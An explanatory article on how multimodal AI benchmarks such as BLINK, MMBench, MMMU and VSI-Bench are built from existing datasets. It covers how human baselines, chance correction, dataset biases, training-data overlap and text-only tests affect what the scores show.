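# Multimodal benchmarks built from existing datasets: how they are made, how humans are used as the reference, and what the comparison shows

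## What these benchmarks are and what their scores are used to claim

A multimodal benchmark is a fixed set of questions about images, used to measure and compare AI models. One question in *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph with two circled points, A and B, and asks which is closer to the camera. The recorded answer is B. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, answered A, with the explanation that A was on the edge of a roof near the front of the building and B was further back. On 124 questions of this kind, people chose the recorded answer 99% of the time and GPT-4V 59%.

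Most papers that introduce such a benchmark print a table like this, with a row for each model and one for people. Many of the benchmark questions come from older image datasets that researchers had annotated for some other purpose. Whether scores of 99 and 59 show a gap in depth perception depends on information the table omits, including what the percentages count.

### Models, items and accuracy

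A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Many papers prefer "multimodal large language model" or "large multimodal model" for much the same thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the standard design, which has three parts. A vision encoder $g$ turns the image $X_v$ into a list of numerical vectors that describe patches of the picture, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A projector $P$ then maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, $H_v = P(Z_v)$. The language model receives $H_v$ together with the encoded question $H_q$ and produces its answer $Y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

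$$p(Y \mid H_v, H_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid H_v, H_q, y_{<i})$$

The model is given both the picture and the question, but the design doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the picture. A language model trained on a lot of text may be able to answer from the question and its options alone.

An item is one test question with everything needed to pose and mark it. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) defines an item as a quadruple $(Q, C, I, A)$: a question, two to four answer options, an image and the correct answer. The recorded correct answer is the item's label, and the wrong options are distractors. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the label.

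Many models answer multiple-choice questions with a paragraph instead of the letter of an option. Evaluators usually search the reply for a letter and, if that fails, have a second language model match the reply to an option. This matching can change scores a lot. On MMBench, it raised the score of one small model, VisualGLM-6B, from 39.9% to 63.1%. The matcher, GPT-4, agreed with human judgement in 91.5% of cases, so it also adds some error.

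MMBench also has a stricter scoring rule, CircularEval. Evaluators pose each four-option item four times, shifting the options one place each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time gets credit for about one item in 256, instead of one in four on a single pass. Accuracies on the same items may therefore not be comparable if the scoring rules differ.

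### From single tasks to broad suites

The older datasets each tested one task. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected descriptions of everyday photographs from crowd workers and built a server that scores a machine's caption by its overlap with those descriptions. To get a human figure, they collected one more caption for each test image and scored it as if a machine had written it. On BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, the human captions scored 0.217 against five references per image and 0.471 on a subset of images with forty. The second score was higher because the server had more sentences to match against.

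Visual question answering came next. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, asked crowd workers to write questions about a picture that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person looking at it could easily answer. They gathered three questions for each of 204,721 COCO photographs and ten human answers to each question, and scored a model's answer by

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

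Full credit requires agreement with three people out of ten. People scored 83.30% under this rule, and the best model scored 58.16%. People probably lost some points because the rule compares strings of characters and so counts synonyms as disagreement.

This strictness was one reason to look for new benchmarks once VLMs could hold a conversation. Liu and colleagues complain that a model gets no credit for answering "bicycle" when the reference is "bike", and that a single score on one task is little evidence of which abilities a model has. The broad suites of 2023 were a response to these problems. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covered 14 subtasks, from counting objects to reading code, with two questions for each image, one with the correct answer yes and the other no. MMBench followed with 3,217 multiple-choice items (in its revised version) across 20 abilities.

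Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MM-Vet*, went the other way and dropped the options altogether. Their 218 questions call for free answers, and GPT-4 grades each answer with a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}{N} \times 100\%$$

GPT-4's grades varied from run to run even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so Yu and colleagues graded everything five times and averaged the results. In late 2023, *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) raised the difficulty to college level, with 11,550 questions in 30 subjects. *BLINK*, in April 2024, returned to basic visual perception. It argued that the perception questions in earlier suites mostly tested whether a model could recognise objects, so it used 14 tasks from classic computer vision, including judging depth and surface colour and matching the same point across two views.

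*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of this history, describes a cycle in which models saturate one test and researchers build a harder one. This account fits the dates reasonably well, but it leaves out how much the material used to build the tests changed.

### Where the items come from

Some items come from repurposed datasets. For the dataset Depth in the Wild, annotators recorded which of two points in a photograph was nearer. BLINK reuses these judgements as labels and adds circles to mark the points, a question and two answer options. This saves annotation work, but the original judgements were made to provide data for depth-estimation systems and may make poor test questions. A model may also have trained on the dataset.

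Benchmarks also draw on existing exams. Yue and colleagues had about 50 college students collect questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks, and write new ones where necessary. They chose college exams because they wanted to compare models with skilled adults, whom these exams are designed to assess. This is reasonable, but examiners can assume that human candidates see normally and have lived in the world, so they don't need to test for either. Exam questions also circulate with their answers. To reduce the chance that models had seen both in training, the collectors were told to prefer questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of the book.

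The remaining items are newly written, like those in VQA. MME takes images from public datasets but uses only handwritten questions and answers, to avoid leakage. Most suites mix their sources. More than 80% of MMBench's questions come from the internet, and volunteers wrote the rest about images from public datasets. MM-Vet has 187 images from around the web, ten from an older commonsense dataset with reworded questions, and three chest X-rays. BLINK adds puzzles collected by hand to a large amount of repurposed material. A single accuracy score for such a suite averages items with quite different origins.

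### Correcting for chance

With two options, a coin gets half the items right. The chance level $c$ is the accuracy that random guessing would produce, and it differs between benchmarks and between tasks within one benchmark. A standard correction puts scores on a common scale. Suppose an answerer works out the answer to a fraction $k$ of the items and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

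$$a = k + (1-k)\,c \quad\text{and therefore}\quad k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

The corrected score is 0% for pure guessing and 100% for answering every question correctly. Chance accuracy on BLINK is 38.09%, the mean over 14 tasks with two, three or four options. GPT-4V's accuracy of 51.26% becomes $(51.26 - 38.09)/(100 - 38.09)$, or about 21%, and the human accuracy of 95.70% becomes about 93%.

| Items | Answerer | Chance (%) | Accuracy (%) | Corrected (%) |
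|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, all tasks | GPT-4V | 38.09 | 51.26 | 21 |
| BLINK, all tasks | People | 38.09 | 95.70 | 93 |
| BLINK, relative depth | GPT-4V | 50 | 58.87 | 18 |
| BLINK, relative depth | People | 50 | 99.19 | 98 |
| MMMU, test set | GPT-4V | 23.9 | 55.7 | 42 |
| MMMU, validation set | Students, middle scorer | 22.1 | 82.6 | 78 |

GPT-4V's raw scores on BLINK and MMMU are less than five points apart, but after correction for chance, its MMMU score is twice its BLINK score.

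The human score reported for BLINK, 95.70%, is the mean over 13 tasks and leaves out the IQ test, on which people scored 80%. The chance and GPT-4V figures cover all 14 tasks. On that basis people average 94.58%, or 91% after correcting for chance. The difference matters little here, but a two-point error of this kind could decide a comparison between people and a model that scores in the nineties.

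The correction assumes that an answerer either knows the answer or guesses at random. Real answerers may also rule out one distractor and hesitate between the remaining options, or be confidently wrong. In BLINK's jigsaw task, where the model chooses which of two image pieces fits a gap, Qwen-VL-Max scored 3.33% against a chance level of 50%, which gives a corrected score of minus 93%. Random guessing would almost never score that low over 150 items, so either something steered the model to the wrong piece or the marking failed to find its choice in the reply. Scores close to chance may not come from random guessing either. On the visual similarity task, nine of the 17 models scored exactly 46.32%, which is 63 items out of 136. Most likely, all nine gave the same letter every time, or nearly so, and that letter was correct for 63 items.

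Small samples also make scores harder to interpret. Coin-flip guesses on 124 depth items would score between about 41% and 59% about 95% of the time. GPT-4V's 58.87% is at the edge of that range, so this score alone is not enough to say with much confidence that it judged depth at all.

These scores are now out of date. By January 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard page *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)* listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4% on BLINK's validation items, or about 80% after correction for guessing. Newer tests have replaced BLINK as the hard test. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score between 43.6% and 55.5% on depth and 3D perception in PerceptionBench. Interpreting these scores also requires knowing the number of answer options, since 50% is chance level on items with two options but a corrected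 score of 33% on items with four.

### What the scores are supposed to show

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is named for. It matters when Fu and colleagues offer the depth task as a "proxy" for whether a model's geometric understanding comes close to a person's, because they are inferring an ability from a score.

A model's score on BLINK's depth task, which asks which of two circled points is closer to the camera, can overstate or understate its sense of depth. In many photographs the ground nearest the camera fills the bottom of the frame, so a model that always picked the lower circle might do well with no sense of depth. A model with a good sense of depth might also do badly because it misjudges where the circles are. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4V's errors on BLINK and attributed 20% to wrong circle locations, which were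 common in the depth task, among others.

A human baseline is the score of a group of people on some or all of a benchmark's items, quoted as a reference for models. The group differs between benchmarks. BLINK mostly used pairs of its own authors, while MMMU used 90 college seniors. Writers compare human and model scores to support four claims.

1. The task is solvable. If people score 95%, then the items have answers, the images contain what is needed to find them, and most labels are right. BLINK's designers go further and say that people can solve most of its tasks "within a blink", which is a claim about speed as well.

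2. The model lacks an ability. From GPT-4V's 13-point margin over chance, Fu and colleagues conclude that the perceptual abilities BLINK tests have not yet "emerged" in such models. The inference runs from a low score on the items to the absence of whatever the items are meant to measure.

3. The model has reached human level. Fu and colleagues say this of DepthAnything, a specialist system that does nothing but estimate depth, on the strength of 97.58% against a human 99.59% on BLINK's development items. An earlier and bolder version is in VQA, where Agrawal and colleagues estimated that their best model performed as well as a child of 4.74 years. Their scale came from crowd workers' opinions about how old a person must be to answer each question, and no children took the test. Yue and colleagues are more careful. They regard a strong MMMU score as necessary for an AI at the level of a human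 expert but insufficient to prove it, because nothing ties a given score to a given percentile of skilled adults.

4. The model has passed human level. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on the state of AI, has a chart that sets the human baseline at 100% and shows AI above that line on several benchmarks. The line looks fixed, yet *HumanVQA* (2026) found that the number of models above people on the same items changed with how long the people could look at the image and whether they had read the question first.

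## How older datasets and hand-written questions become test items

Benchmark builders can get the label for an item by reusing an earlier annotator's judgement, computing the answer from measurements, or writing the question and answer themselves. They then choose the incorrect answer options, the wording, and any marks that point to part of the image. These choices affect what the item tests, sometimes in ways the task's name doesn't suggest.

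### The fourteen tasks of BLINK

BLINK uses nearly all of these methods. Fu and colleagues took the material for 12 of its 14 tasks from existing collections and put together the other two by hand. The benchmark has 3,807 multiple-choice questions on 7,358 images.

| Task | Source | Where the label comes from | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | HPatches | Known transform between two views | Three random interest points |
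| Relative reflectance | Intrinsic Images in the Wild | Annotators' judgements of surface colour | The other two of three fixed answers |
| Relative depth | Depth in the Wild | Annotators' judgements of which point is closer | The other point |
| Spatial relations | Visual Spatial Reasoning | True or false mark on a written claim | "Yes" or "no", whichever is wrong |
| Multi-view reasoning | Wild6D | Camera motion between two video frames | The opposite direction |
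| Jigsaw | TARA | Original position of an image piece | One random piece |
| Art style | WikiArt | Style listed for each painting | A painting in another style |
| Object localization | LVIS | Annotator's box around an object | The same box plus random noise |
| Counting | TallyQA | Recorded answer to a human-written question | Three random numbers |
| Visual similarity | DreamSim | People's judgements of similarity | The other image |
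| Semantic correspondence | SPair-71k | Annotated pairs of matching points | Three other annotated points |
| Functional correspondence | FunKPoint | Annotated points with the same use | Three other points |
| Forensics detection | Image generator and web search | Builders' record of which image is a photograph | Three generated images |
| IQ test | Public websites | Answer collected with the puzzle | The puzzle's own options |

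Visual correspondence probably has the most dependable labels, because nobody had to judge anything. HPatches contains photographs of the same scene from different positions or in different light. Each pair comes with a homography, a 3×3 matrix $H$ that maps a point $(x, y)$ in one image to its place $(x', y')$ in the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w x' \\ w y' \\ w \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

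Dividing the first two numbers by the third, $w$, gives the position. Fu and colleagues pick a random interest point (a distinctive spot such as a corner), compute its match in the second image, and pick three other interest points as distractors. A homography is exact only for flat surfaces or for a camera that rotates in place, so the task tests matching on surfaces such as walls and posters better than matching around three-dimensional objects.

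The labels for jigsaw and forensics are also certain, because the builders made the items. For jigsaw, they cut a photograph into nine pieces, showed three from the upper left corner, and asked which of two other pieces fills the gap. For forensics, they generated images from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion XL and searched the web by hand for a real photograph matching each caption. The model has to find the photograph among four images. This tests whether a model can recognise the output of one generator from 2023. Web photographs may also differ from generated images in shape or compression, which a model could use without judging realism.

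Most of the other tasks rely on people's judgements. How good those labels are depends on how earlier researchers collected them.

### From a Flickr photograph to a depth item

BLINK's depth task has the best-documented history. *Single-Image Depth Perception in the Wild* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2016) describes its source dataset, Depth in the Wild. Items went from that dataset to BLINK in four steps.

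1. Chen and colleagues searched Flickr with random words from an English dictionary and left out drawings and clip art.
2. They highlighted two points in each photograph and asked a crowd worker which was closer: point 1, point 2, or hard to tell.
3. A second worker answered the same question. The pair entered the dataset only if both workers picked the same point. Of about 1.24 million images, roughly 500,000 survived.
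4. Fu and colleagues took some of these records, added the circles, the question and the two options, and removed ambiguous items by hand.

Chen and colleagues also mixed in images they had checked themselves and rejected workers who got fewer than 85% of these right. On the checked images, the chance of a wrong answer entering the dataset was below 1%.

The rule that two workers must agree reduces labelling errors, but it also discards many hard cases. Two workers gave the same definite answer 52% of the time when the points were anywhere in the image, but only 32% of the time when the points were at the same height and equally far from the centre. Because of this rule, every depth item in BLINK is one on which two workers had already agreed, which partly explains why people score 99% on the task. The score is weak evidence of how well people judge depth in photographs in general.

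Chen and colleagues also ran into the shortcut mentioned earlier, that the lower of two points is usually closer. With random points, always choosing the lower one agreed with people 85.8% of the time. When they put both points at the same height, the point nearer the centre of the image was closer 71.4% of the time. They then placed the points symmetrically about the centre, which left no simple rule, since the left point was closer in 50.03% of cases. The finished dataset is about half symmetric pairs and half unconstrained pairs, which they kept because they represent natural scenes.

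If BLINK's depth items have the same mix, a program that always chose the lower circle would score about 68%, the average of 85.8% on one half and 50% on the other. GPT-4V scored 58.87%. The source dataset's designers knew about this bias and accepted part of it for their own purposes, but a benchmark that reuses their labels has the same bias.

### Wrong options and simplified answers

Much of an item's difficulty comes from its wrong options. For object localization, Fu and colleagues make a wrong box by adding Gaussian noise to the box that an annotator drew around an object. With too little noise, nobody could tell the boxes apart, and with too much, the answer would be obvious. People scored 98% on these items, so the differences must be fairly easy to see. GPT-4V scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing. The question also has to include a definition of a good box, which is one whose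 edges touch the object's outermost pixels. This is an annotation convention, and a model that knew exactly where the object was could still lose points by not following it.

In the counting task, the wrong options are random numbers. If an image shows three boats and the other options are 9, 14 and 20, a rough impression is enough, but options of 2, 4 and 5 require an exact count. In one published item, the question is how many tall buildings have a flat top, and the options are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Answering it requires deciding which buildings are tall and counting exactly.

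For multi-view reasoning, the source data contains the direction, distance and rotation of a camera's movement between two video frames. Fu and colleagues thought that even people might struggle to describe this motion precisely, so they reduced it to two answers, left or right. This makes items easy to mark, but it raises chance level to 50% and gives an accurate estimate of the motion the same credit as a vague sense of its direction.

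The simplification also added a convention that left means clockwise around the object and right means counter-clockwise. In one published example, the recorded answer is left, but GPT-4V replied that the camera was moving "to the right (clockwise)", which contradicts the convention. GPT-4V may have seen the motion correctly and mixed up the two words, or it may have guessed, but the reply counts as wrong in the accuracy score either way.

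### Circles, layout and wording

An exact spot in a picture is hard to describe in words, so 1,946 of BLINK's questions use a circle, a box or a mask. Fu and colleagues tried red and grey circles with radii of 5, 10 and 15 pixels on 100 validation items from each of three tasks, with images resized to a height of 1,024 pixels. Red worked better than grey on all three tasks. The best size varied by task, so they chose 10 pixels, which was best on average. They used white circles for the reflectance task, where a red mark could interfere with judging colour. The trials measured only GPT-4V's accuracy, so other models might do better with different marks.

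The 2,218 items with several images cause a similar problem. Of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini Pro accepted more than one image at a time. For the rest, the researchers pasted the images side by side with a black margin between them, so the models in BLINK's results table did not all receive the same input. When the researchers did the same for GPT-4V, its accuracy fell on all eight tasks that use several images. On visual similarity it fell from 83.09% to 71.32%, and on visual correspondence from 37.21% to 25%, which is chance level.

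For spatial relations, the builders had GPT-3.5 reword the source. One record has a photograph, the claim "The cow is ahead of the person" and the label "false". GPT-3.5 turned the claim into the question "Is the cow ahead of the person?" with the options yes and no, and the label became "no". The conversion is faithful, but it keeps an ambiguity in the claim. "Ahead of" could refer to the direction the cow is facing, the direction the person is walking, or the view from the camera. The original annotator picked one reading, but the finished item doesn't include that choice.

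### Questions that people collect or write

Reusing labels takes little work, but it limits a benchmark to what earlier researchers chose to annotate. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues started from school subjects instead. They kept the subjects that often use pictures and dropped law and linguistics because they could not find enough material. Students collected about 13,000 questions. The team then looked for duplicates by comparing wording and web addresses, corrected the format, and sorted the questions into four levels of difficulty. They threw out the easiest level, about 10% of the total.

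Removing easy questions keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it means that a score on MMMU is not equivalent to a grade on a college exam, which includes easy questions. The difficulty levels reflect the authors' judgement of what is easy, which may not match what is easy for a model.

Examiners probably wrote most of MMMU's wrong options to catch students' typical mistakes. A model may make different mistakes, such as misreading a diagram, and reach an answer that is not among the options. The missing option is a sign of the mistake, so the model can try again, whereas a student whose wrong answer is listed gets no such sign. Exam questions also test several abilities together. When Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors, they attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

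For MMBench, Liu and colleagues compiled 10 to 20 sample questions for each ability the benchmark tests, and student volunteers added more. Among the items with images from public datasets, 179 use COCO and 156 use ScienceQA. The team took these images from validation sets, where such sets existed, to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. In the main text, the team describes the questions about these images as self-constructed, but the appendix indicates that they selected some from the original datasets.

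MMBench's main contribution to item design is CircularEval, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly in every rotation of the options. Rotation removes most lucky guesses, but it also lowers scores for other reasons. GPT-4V scored 85.1% on the development items when asked each one once. If every item had four options and the model either answered reliably or guessed at random, it answered about 80% of items reliably and should have scored about 80% under rotation. It scored 74.3%. The remaining difference probably comes from items where the model favoured a particular letter or its answer varied between two options. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so most of its correct answers depended on the position of the correct option.

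For *MME-RealWorld*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted items that were hard because of the image. They selected 13,366 high-resolution images from a pool of more than 300,000, including street scenes, satellite pictures, financial charts, and frames from traffic and surveillance cameras. A team of 25 annotators and seven researchers wrote 29,429 question-answer pairs, one of which requires counting 133 vehicles. The object each question asked about could take up at most a tenth of the image, so that nobody would spot the answer at a glance.

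Under these rules, a low score may reflect the resolution at which a model processes images rather than how well it understands them. The images average about 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, and some are far larger, so a model that shrinks its input may make the object too small to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote the distractors by hand, using text from elsewhere in the image or answers close to the correct one, so that recognising a word in the picture isn't enough. A fifth option, E, lets the model answer that none of the others is right. Random guessing would score 20%, yet GPT-4o mini scored 6.69% on the satellite images and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 13.99%. One likely reason is that these models often chose E, or declined to answer, when they couldn't make out the object. If so, a model that responds this way would score lower than one that guesses.

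### Questions generated from 3D scans

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used programs to generate most of the questions in VSI-Bench, the benchmark in *Thinking in Space*. It has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces, which come from three datasets built for reconstructing rooms in 3D: 150 from ARKitScenes, 88 from ScanNet and 50 from ScanNet++. The scans come with a box around each annotated object. Yang and colleagues converted them to a common format that records the room's size and centre, the number of objects of each kind, and the position of each box.

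A program then fills in question templates from the record. For example, one template reads "How many {category}(s) are in this room?" Seven of the eight tasks work this way, and people wrote the items for the eighth, route planning. To get the distance between two objects, the program samples points inside their boxes $B_1$ and $B_2$ and takes the shortest distance between any two of them:

$$d = \min_{p \in B_1,\ q \in B_2} \lVert p - q \rVert$$

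The recorded distance is between the boxes around the objects, which may differ from the distance between the objects themselves. A box around an L-shaped sofa contains some empty floor, so a table in the bend of the L could have a recorded distance of almost zero from the sofa.

Yang and colleagues dropped questions in which the distances were too similar. For example, they excluded a question about which of four objects is nearest to the bed if any two of the four distances differed by less than 15 centimetres, or 30 centimetres in rooms larger than 40 square metres. They also removed rare and very small objects, to test spatial reasoning rather than eyesight. Both choices make the labels more reliable and the rooms simpler than real ones.

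Questions with numerical answers need a scoring rule that rewards near misses. For a prediction $\hat{y}$ and a true value $y$, Yang and colleagues use the mean relative accuracy,

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y} < 1 - \theta\right)$$

where $\theta$ takes the ten values 0.5, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. An answer of four when the true count is five has a relative error of 0.2. It passes six of the ten thresholds and earns 0.6. An answer of three when the true count is two has a relative error of 0.5 and earns nothing, although both answers are off by one.

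VSI-Bench's builders excluded objects that appear only once from its counting questions, so the lowest possible answer is two. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the counting answers are "2". A model that always replies "2" gets full credit on those items and 0.4 on every item where the answer is three. They found similar patterns in CV-Bench, another benchmark with generated questions. In its depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases in none of 42. These patterns are unintended results of the rooms, selection rules and templates, and they allow a model to score well without using the visual input.

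BLINK's depth labels come from Depth in the Wild and record answers that two people agreed on, so people will naturally do well on them. VSI-Bench's labels are measurements from scans, and people can misjudge those measurements. People scored between 94% and 100% on its layout and order tasks, but their scores were much closer to the best model's when they had to estimate sizes and distances. The gap between people and models therefore depends partly on whether the labels record human judgements or physical measurements.

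### What comes with a reused dataset

A benchmark that reuses a dataset inherits its selection of images. One depth test is built from Flickr photos, so it contains only scenes that Flickr users had already chosen to photograph. VSI-Bench contains the rooms that earlier teams scanned, except those whose 3D reconstructions were too incomplete. A good score on either benchmark is only weak evidence about other kinds of scene, such as a dark warehouse or the view from a robot's arm.

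Annotation errors in the source datasets also carry over into the test items. Yang and colleagues found such errors in the source annotations of VSI-Bench and designed their review to trace them. Reviewers answered the questions without seeing the labels and flagged those where they thought the recorded answer was wrong. The team then looked for the cause, which might be a single bad record or a rule that had produced many bad items, and corrected or removed it. This catches more errors than checking items one at a time, because one wrong object count in the source can make the answers to several questions wrong.

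Labeling conventions are harder to notice than labeling errors, because nobody made a mistake. BLINK's art-style labels follow the categories of WikiArt, an online collection of paintings. In one published item, GPT-4V described the reference picture as an expressive sketch, the first option as realistic and the second as Cubist. The recorded answer was the second option. Two pictures can share a WikiArt category without looking much alike, so a person or model judging by appearance can disagree with the label for good reasons.

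Licences limit the choice of material as well. Yue and colleagues told their collectors to avoid websites that prohibit copying, and Fu and colleagues took their IQ puzzles from sources with permissive licences. Fu and colleagues found their forensics photographs through web searches, and they ask copyright owners who object to contact them. Respecting licences has a drawback, because material that anyone may copy is also more likely to end up in training data.

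### Training overlap

Models may have trained on a benchmark's source datasets, since these are published for people to use. Chen and colleagues offered Depth in the Wild for both testing and training. Developers of open VLMs collect many such datasets. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merges more than 200 public datasets into a training set of 24 million samples. The paper cites Visual Spatial Reasoning, the source of BLINK's spatial items, so the training set probably includes Visual Spatial Reasoning.

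Wiedmann and colleagues also convert annotations much as benchmark builders do, for example by turning "cat left of dog" into a yes-or-no question. A model can therefore train on the same image and fact as a test item, and on nearly the same question, although nobody has copied the test. Spatial relations and counting were among the early models' best tasks on BLINK, and the sources for both already consisted of written claims and questions. The models may have done well because they had trained on the same or similar data, or because both tasks are close to ordinary object recognition, which they were already good at.

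To measure overlap, Wiedmann and colleagues used a copy-detection model to turn every image in FineVision and in 66 public benchmarks into a numerical vector. They flagged a training image if its similarity to any test image reached 0.95, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. They found less overlap than in three earlier open training sets, and it was concentrated in a few benchmarks. They left the flagged images in the released dataset, arguing that a match doesn't prove contamination. Two photographs of the same landmark can look almost identical, and a training image may come with a question unrelated to the one in the test.

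Estimates of overlap vary widely. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects several from earlier work. One team found that less than 1% of four standard test sets overlapped with its images from Instagram. OpenAI's researchers found up to 21.5% overlap with the training data of CLIP, which many VLMs use to encode images. Estimates for LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, were between 1% and 5%. Most of these figures come from the models' makers, who used different detection methods, so the differences may reflect the methods as much as the data.

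*Bee* (2025), which introduces a training set of 15 million samples, reports a more reassuring result. A comparison with 66,682 evaluation samples found 29 overlaps, none of them in MMMU. The comparison used compact fingerprints of images and question texts, which are good at finding copies of a whole item. If a match requires both fingerprints to agree, this method would miss items that pair an old image with a new question, as repurposed benchmarks do.

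Overlap also doesn't always raise scores. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compared medical test images with figures from open-access medical papers, a common source of training data. It flagged 247 of the 1,061 English items (23.3%) in SLAKE, a benchmark of questions about medical scans. Models did not give detectably higher probability to the correct answers on the flagged items. Most likely, the flagged images showed the same view of different patients. Two people's chest X-rays look much alike, but having seen one doesn't reveal what is wrong with the other.

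Many pathology benchmarks come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples that developers also use for training. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) checked whether the benchmarks and training data shared patient cases or hospitals. Hospital overlap was always higher than case overlap, even where developers appeared to have removed the shared cases. Both kinds of overlap left detectable traces in how models represent the slides, and the paper measured inflated scores in several published models. Benchmarks from other archives had no overlap of either kind. Slides from one hospital can share features such as staining, which may help a model guess the answer without recognising the disease.

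Training data can overlap with a generated benchmark even when the two share no images, and a search for duplicate images would miss this. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 new questions about rooms that are not in the test, and trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points. When they withheld the videos during the test, the score still rose by 18.8 points, so the model had mostly learned which answers the templates tend to produce.

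## What happens when the image is taken away

In a text-only test, a model gets the question and the answer options but no image. Brown and colleagues ran one by withholding the videos from the model they had trained on VSI-Bench's templates. Such tests predate VLMs. The VQA paper reported scores for models given only the question. On Visual7W, another early benchmark, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also received the image. Today's language models contain far more knowledge, so they can answer more questions without the image.

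### Replacing the image with a description

In 2024, Fu and colleagues ran a milder test, replacing the image with a description. GPT-4V described each image in detail, including the position of any circles, without being given the question. A text-only version of GPT-4 then answered from the description. The researchers reasoned that if this works as well as showing the image to a VLM, the benchmark requires little more than recognising things, which is the part of vision that is easiest to put into words.

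On MMBench, GPT-4 given image descriptions instead of images scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V with images. On MMMU it scored 47.2%, 9.6 points below GPT-4V. On BLINK it did no better than chance.

Fu and colleagues quote an MMBench question about why "this hummingbird" is called ruby-throated. The question includes the bird's name and the colour of its throat, so a language model may not even need the description. The text-only model was a different version of GPT-4 and may have reasoned better, so its 5.7-point lead doesn't mean that images made GPT-4V worse.

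The MMMU result is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues conclude that captions contain much of the visual information that MMMU requires, but they don't report how GPT-4 scored on the questions alone. Brown and colleagues later tested GPT-4o this way, and it correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set. The models and questions differ, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't show how much the captions helped, but much of the 47.2% score with captions probably came from the questions themselves.

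A language model that answered BLINK's questions from GPT-4V's general descriptions of the images scored at chance level. GPT-4V had scored only 13 points above chance when it saw the images, so its descriptions were unlikely to contain the right answers. The result shows that these descriptions leave out what BLINK asks about, but it doesn't show that words can't express it. A person who looked at a photograph of a roof could write "point B is nearer", and a language model could answer from that.

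### Filtering MMMU with text-only models

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) noticed that language models could answer some MMMU questions without the image, so they used text-only tests to rebuild the benchmark as *MMMU-Pro*. One question shows a cartoon and asks which group gave the Grange its strongest support: western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists or middle-class managers. Llama 3 70B, which can't process images, identified the Grange as a nineteenth-century farmers' organisation and chose correctly. Another question asks for the five stages of a viral infection shown in a figure. Llama 3 replied that it could not see the image, then gave the standard order, which was the recorded answer.

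The rebuilding had five steps.

1. Four open language models answered the MMMU questions ten times each without the images. They had to answer even if they replied that they needed to see the picture.
2. A question counted as answerable by a model if the model was right more than five times. The team removed every question that at least three of the four models could answer.
3. From the rest, they drew 1,800 questions, 60 in each of 30 subjects.
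4. They raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
5. They made a second version of each item in which the question appears only inside a screenshot or photograph.

A model that guesses at random among four options has only about a 2% chance of being right more than five times out of ten, so luck alone would almost never remove a question. But a bias shared by three of the models could. For example, if all three tend to pick the longest option, they will succeed on questions where that option is correct. The rule also keeps any question that only two of the four models can answer, even if those two are right every time.

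The table follows two models through these steps, with the correction for guessing applied to each score.

| Items | Chance (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o, corrected (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-72B (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-72B, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 22.1 | 69.1 | 60 | 56.8 | 45 |
| After filtering, four options | 24.9 | 64.7 | 53 | 52.3 | 36 |
| After filtering, ten options | 12.8 | 54.0 | 47 | 38.0 | 29 |
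| Ten options, question inside the image | 12.4 | 49.7 | 43 | 24.0 | 13 |

The paper's main result is that scores fall by 16.8 to 26.9 points, depending on the model, from MMMU validation to the average of the two ten-option scores. In raw accuracy, the extra options appear to matter most, lowering GPT-4o's score by 10.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the filter. After correction for guessing, the two losses are about 6 and 7 points, so roughly half of the fall from the extra options comes from the lower chance level. The filter's effect is uncertain because the first row uses a different set of questions from the others.

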